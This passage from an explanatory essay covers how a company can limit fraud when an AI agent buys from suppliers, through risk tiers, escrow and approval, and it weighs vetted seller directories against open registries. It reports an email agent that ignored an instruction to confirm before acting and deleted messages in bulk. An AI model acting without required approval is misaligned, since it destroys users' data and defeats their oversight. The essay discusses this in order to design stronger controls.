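| Reversible payment | The supplier keeps the money and sends nothing | Most of the price stays in escrow until the parts pass inspection |
| A record of what happened | The company can't prove its case or find the step that failed | Software outside the agent logs the instructions, checks, approvals and receipts |
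| A rule for stopping and asking | The agent carries on after something has gone wrong | A change of bank account halts the order |

A company can meet some of these requirements on its own, such as setting spending limits and keeping a log. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools for overseeing an agent are useful even if few others adopt them, while an agent identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Reversible payment is harder because sellers may resist it. Chan and colleagues note that merchants find it hard to predict demand if buyers can undo their orders.

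Somebody must also be able to check the result of the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which the principal keeps splitting a task until someone can verify each part precisely. The company could therefore replace "find a good supplier", which nobody can check precisely, with "find three suppliers whose certificates the issuer confirms". It can also split the order by first buying £400 worth of sample parts, which its engineers measure against the drawing. A good sample shows that the supplier can make the part, but it is much weaker evidence that he will deliver once he has a far larger sum, so the company still needs to hold back most of the payment.

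### A policy for the company's first order

Blackburn and colleagues sort payments into three risk tiers, based on factors such as the payee's history, the payment's value, and whether anyone can reverse it. The company could start with a simpler policy based mainly on value. The amounts below are illustrative.

| First order | Checks | Approval | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £500 | Software finds the supplier in a trade body's list and matches its web address | The agent, up to £1,000 a month across all new suppliers | By card, using a number that works once for the agreed amount |
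| Over £500, up to £5,000 | The same, and issuers confirm the important certificates; an employee phones a number from the trade body to confirm the bank account | One buyer | Into escrow; the supplier gets it after warehouse staff check the goods |
| Over £5,000 | The same, and a sample order; the supplier proves that whoever signs can bind the firm; an inspector chosen by the company examines the parts | Two people, who check the bank account separately | A 10% deposit; the rest waits in escrow until the parts pass inspection |

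In the lowest tier, the company can lose at most £1,000 a month, even if every new supplier cheats and the card issuer refuses every refund. Blackburn and colleagues would also require a person to approve any new payee. That is sensible for large payments, but someone would also have to approve a £30 box of screws. The monthly cap limits losses with much less work.

The highest tier makes a big difference to the £20,000 order. When the company paid in advance to save £1,000, it needed to be 95% sure that the supplier was honest. Now it risks only the £2,000 deposit. If the inspector charges £300, and only when there are parts to inspect, an honest deal saves £700. The company then needs:

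*p* > 2,000/(700 + 2,000), or about 0.74

The escrow also protects the supplier, who might otherwise spend weeks making parts for a buyer who never pays. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that contracts protect both sides, for example by compensating the supplier if the buyer cancels.

A fraudster could try to avoid the stricter tiers by persuading the agent to place forty £500 orders instead of one for £20,000. The policy should therefore add up all orders from the same supplier and from any other supplier that uses the same bank account. An irreversible payment should move up a tier whatever its size, and so should an order from a firm that isn't on the trade body's list.

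The tier determines how carefully the company checks an order, not whether it goes ahead. A £20,000 order may pass every check, while a £50 order may fail the first one. In any tier, the software should stop and ask a person if:

- the supplier's name, address or bank details change after approval
- two sources disagree about something important
- a check gives no answer
- the supplier asks for a different method of payment

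*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends basing the response to a failure on whether the step can be undone. If a supplier fails its first check, the software can try another. If an irreversible payment looks wrong, the software should stop it or call a person. An order should also lapse if nobody answers, because otherwise a fraudster could send new bank details overnight and wait for the order to go through at the deadline.

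### Human approval and its limits

A language model can forget an instruction to ask for approval. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, when she let an agent manage her email. She had told it to "confirm before acting", but her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and started deleting messages in bulk. A company that lets an agent make payments should therefore enforce approval outside the model, with a payment system that won't release the money until it has a person's signature.

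Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore requests for approval if these are too frequent or too complicated, and that they tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. People may also overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Checking invoices is a different task, but someone who approves orders all day will also see very few frauds and may miss them for the same reason.

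Asking a person to approve fewer orders can catch more fraud. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a day and a person spends two minutes checking each, which takes six hours and 40 minutes. By the afternoon they are clicking "approve" without reading, and over the day they catch 20% of the frauds. If software instead picks out the ten riskiest orders, these include 60% of the frauds, and the person catches 80% of those, they will catch 48% of all frauds in 20 minutes. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how well the software chooses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says it is still an open question how many agents one person can reliably supervise, and that the number probably varies with the task.

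The approver also has to rely on what the screen shows. Blackburn and colleagues describe a case in which two people approve a payment on screen, but the details they see don't match the file the company later sends to the bank. They propose tying the approval to a hash of the payee, account, amount and other details, so that the payment system rejects the order if anyone changes them afterwards.

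But as with AP2's mandates, the approver may still sign off on a mistake the agent has put on the screen. The important facts on the screen should therefore come from outside the agent, and each should be shown with its source. For example, the screen should show "Account confirmed by phone on Tuesday, using the trade body's number" instead of an unhelpful "Supplier verified" written by the agent.

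A second approver adds little protection if both people read the same summary. In the policy's highest tier, each must confirm the bank account separately, so someone forging an invoice would have to fool two people who got their information in different ways.

Another AI system could do some of the reviewing. Chan and colleagues think AI systems may eventually be better than people at catching problems, but note that a cheaper reviewer may be less effective. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its manager did. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI companies might hesitate to offer controls that limit profitable activities, such as purchases. A company that depends on its agent should probably get its approval software from a supplier that doesn't earn commission on the agent's purchases.

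### The gap in checking sellers

Even a careful approver needs someone to confirm that the supplier is genuine, but the industry has done much more to verify buyers' agents than to verify suppliers. Chris Jones, a payments consultant cited in Vorniceanu (2026), says Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all built systems to help merchants recognise legitimate agents, but there is almost no equivalent for checking merchants. He gives the fake Russell & Bromley shops as an example of the result.

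Jones slightly overstates the gap, because the firms that process card payments must already check a merchant's website when they sign the merchant up. He mentions this and suggests that the checks may need to be continuous. But agents can't see these checks, and an agent that finds a shop through a search index doesn't learn the result before it tries to pay.

In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers proposes a "Know Your Agent" framework that would establish who an agent is, what it may do, who is accountable for it and how it behaves. He runs Socure, which sells identity checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that researchers and companies agree most on how to attribute actions to agents, mainly through identity credentials, while systems for detecting and remedying harm are less mature. According to Goenka and colleagues,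 AP2 assumes that the merchant is honest.

Government standards work has also focused first on the agent. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organisations should identify agents, grant and limit their permissions, and log their actions, and whether existing standards such as OAuth can do this. Answers to these questions would help the company limit its agent and record what it does, and help a supplier recognise the agent, but they wouldn't help the company check whether the supplier has a factory.

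One likely reason for the imbalance is that merchants can lose money when a customer denies authorising an order, so they and the card networks have good reason to pay for proof about buyers. A household that might buy one handbag from an unknown shop has much less reason to pay for an investigation of the shop, although thousands of such households together would benefit from one.

### The case for vetted directories

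A directory can do that investigation once for everybody. If vetting a shop costs £200 and 1,000 households then buy from it, the check costs 20p per purchase, far below the £35 that a perfect check is worth to the household buying the handbag.

Visa's Agentic Directory is probably the closest thing to this. It lists merchants Visa has verified as legitimate, and Jones says agents using Visa's infrastructure will deal only with merchants in it. Visa also offers a test called Agent Score, which measures whether a shop's website can handle orders from agents. A clone of a real shop could score very well, because the test doesn't check who owns the site.

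Marketplaces can go further. Jones describes how they check a seller's identity, business registration and payments when it joins, and then monitor its behaviour. Some also act as the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and takes the payment. If the handbag never arrives, the household can then claim from a large company with a known address instead of a shop that has vanished. The platform loses money when it admits a fraudster, so it has a strong reason to check sellers carefully.

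A directory that takes fees from sellers and pays nothing when they cheat has one less reason to vet them. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, but Chan and colleagues report that it often made no checks. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a badge and could get one about as easily as any other site. An agent that treated the badge as a good sign would have been worse off than one that ignored it.

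Before relying on a directory, a buyer should ask what it checks, how often it removes sellers, and who pays if a listed shop turns out to be fake.

### The case for open registries and independent issuers

The alternative is to let many organisations vouch for sellers. A brand could sign a credential for each authorised shop, a trade body could do the same for its members, and a testing laboratory could confirm the certificates it has issued. Any seller could publish these in an open registry, and each buyer would decide which issuers to trust.

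Small sellers have the most to gain from this. The £200 check adds 20p to the price of each bag for a shop with 1,000 customers, but £10 for a leatherworker who sells 20 bags a year. A marketplace's commission can be a bigger obstacle. If the new shop, which charges £275, had to pay 15% commission, it would need to charge about £324 to receive the same amount. The household would then have no reason to buy from it, because it would pay only £315 at the familiar shop.

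Mistakes also spread further when everyone uses the same directory. If the directory admits a clone, every agent that relies on it may buy from the clone. If it wrongly removes an honest shop, that shop may lose nearly all its orders from agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns more generally that a lack of diversity makes failures happen together.

The paper also argues that central registries of agents are unlikely to scale, and favours decentralised market hubs where sellers bid for work and prove their skills with digital certificates. It doesn't test this claim, and size alone may not stop a central registry from working. According to Jones, PayPal automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants for sales through AI services, accepting their membership of its platform in place of a new check. Keeping checks meaningful for millions of sellers is harder than enrolling them.

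Open registries have that problem too, as the placeholder agents and suspected fake reviewers in ERC-8004 showed. The household's agent would also need a list of issuers to trust. If nearly everybody accepts the same default list, whoever writes it becomes a gatekeeper. Still, a buyer can change a default list more easily than a shop can leave the only marketplace with customers.

### Amazon and Perplexity

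A marketplace can also decide which buyers' agents to let in. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop. A federal judge temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

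The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban in August. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer, but its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that this made the visits Perplexity's own, but the court held that the customers, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon under the federal computer-hacking law. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

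Amazon then relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

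At the start of December, a judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling lifted a ban on Perplexity under one hacking law, but it didn't require Amazon to allow agents. Mondaq notes that the ruling also leaves open who is responsible for what agents do online.

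Some of Amazon's objections are about safety. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use the details without seeing them. Marketplaces have to deal with stolen accounts, so they have good reason to want agents to identify themselves. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and Perplexity accuses it of wanting customers to see its advertising. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so a rule against unsafe agents may also keep out competitors.

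The household might therefore be able to get Amazon's protection only through an agent Amazon accepts. A directory could avoid some of this conflict by giving each vetted seller a credential to show anywhere, without also controlling the checkout. A seller that passed one good check could then show the result to any buyer's agent, and a rejected seller could apply to another directory.

### Evidence that would decide between them

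The most useful figure would be the share of purchases lost to fraud, before and after refunds, for similar goods from each kind of seller. A simple comparison could mislead, because a marketplace may attract safer sellers. With the operators' consent, researchers could test the checks directly by submitting applications from clones they had built and from real small shops, then counting how many fakes each system admits and how many honest sellers it turns away.

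They would need about 2,300 purchases from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% fraud rate from a 2% one. At £275 a bag, that would cost more than £1.2 million, so they would do better to buy cheaper goods or get dispute records from card networks.

The buyer also has to weigh the fraud rate against the price of protection. For a household with no other recourse, fraud protection alone justifies a 15% commission only if it lowers the chance of losing the money by at least 15 percentage points. That is plausible if 20% of the unfamiliar shops offering the bag are fraudulent, but impossible if only 2% are. A marketplace's commission also covers other services, such as delivery, and a directory that only vets sellers could charge far less.

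Evidence of how directories act as gatekeepers also matters. The case for using them is much stronger if they approve small sellers quickly, explain rejections, and treat competitors' agents like their own. Even a low fraud rate might not justify giving one directory control if it raises fees once sellers can't leave, or excludes competitors without a safety reason.

Until there is such evidence, the company can use a vetted directory to find suppliers and still ask an independent issuer to confirm the one it chooses. For the £20,000 order, a phone call to the trade body could reveal a mistake in the directory before the company pays the deposit.
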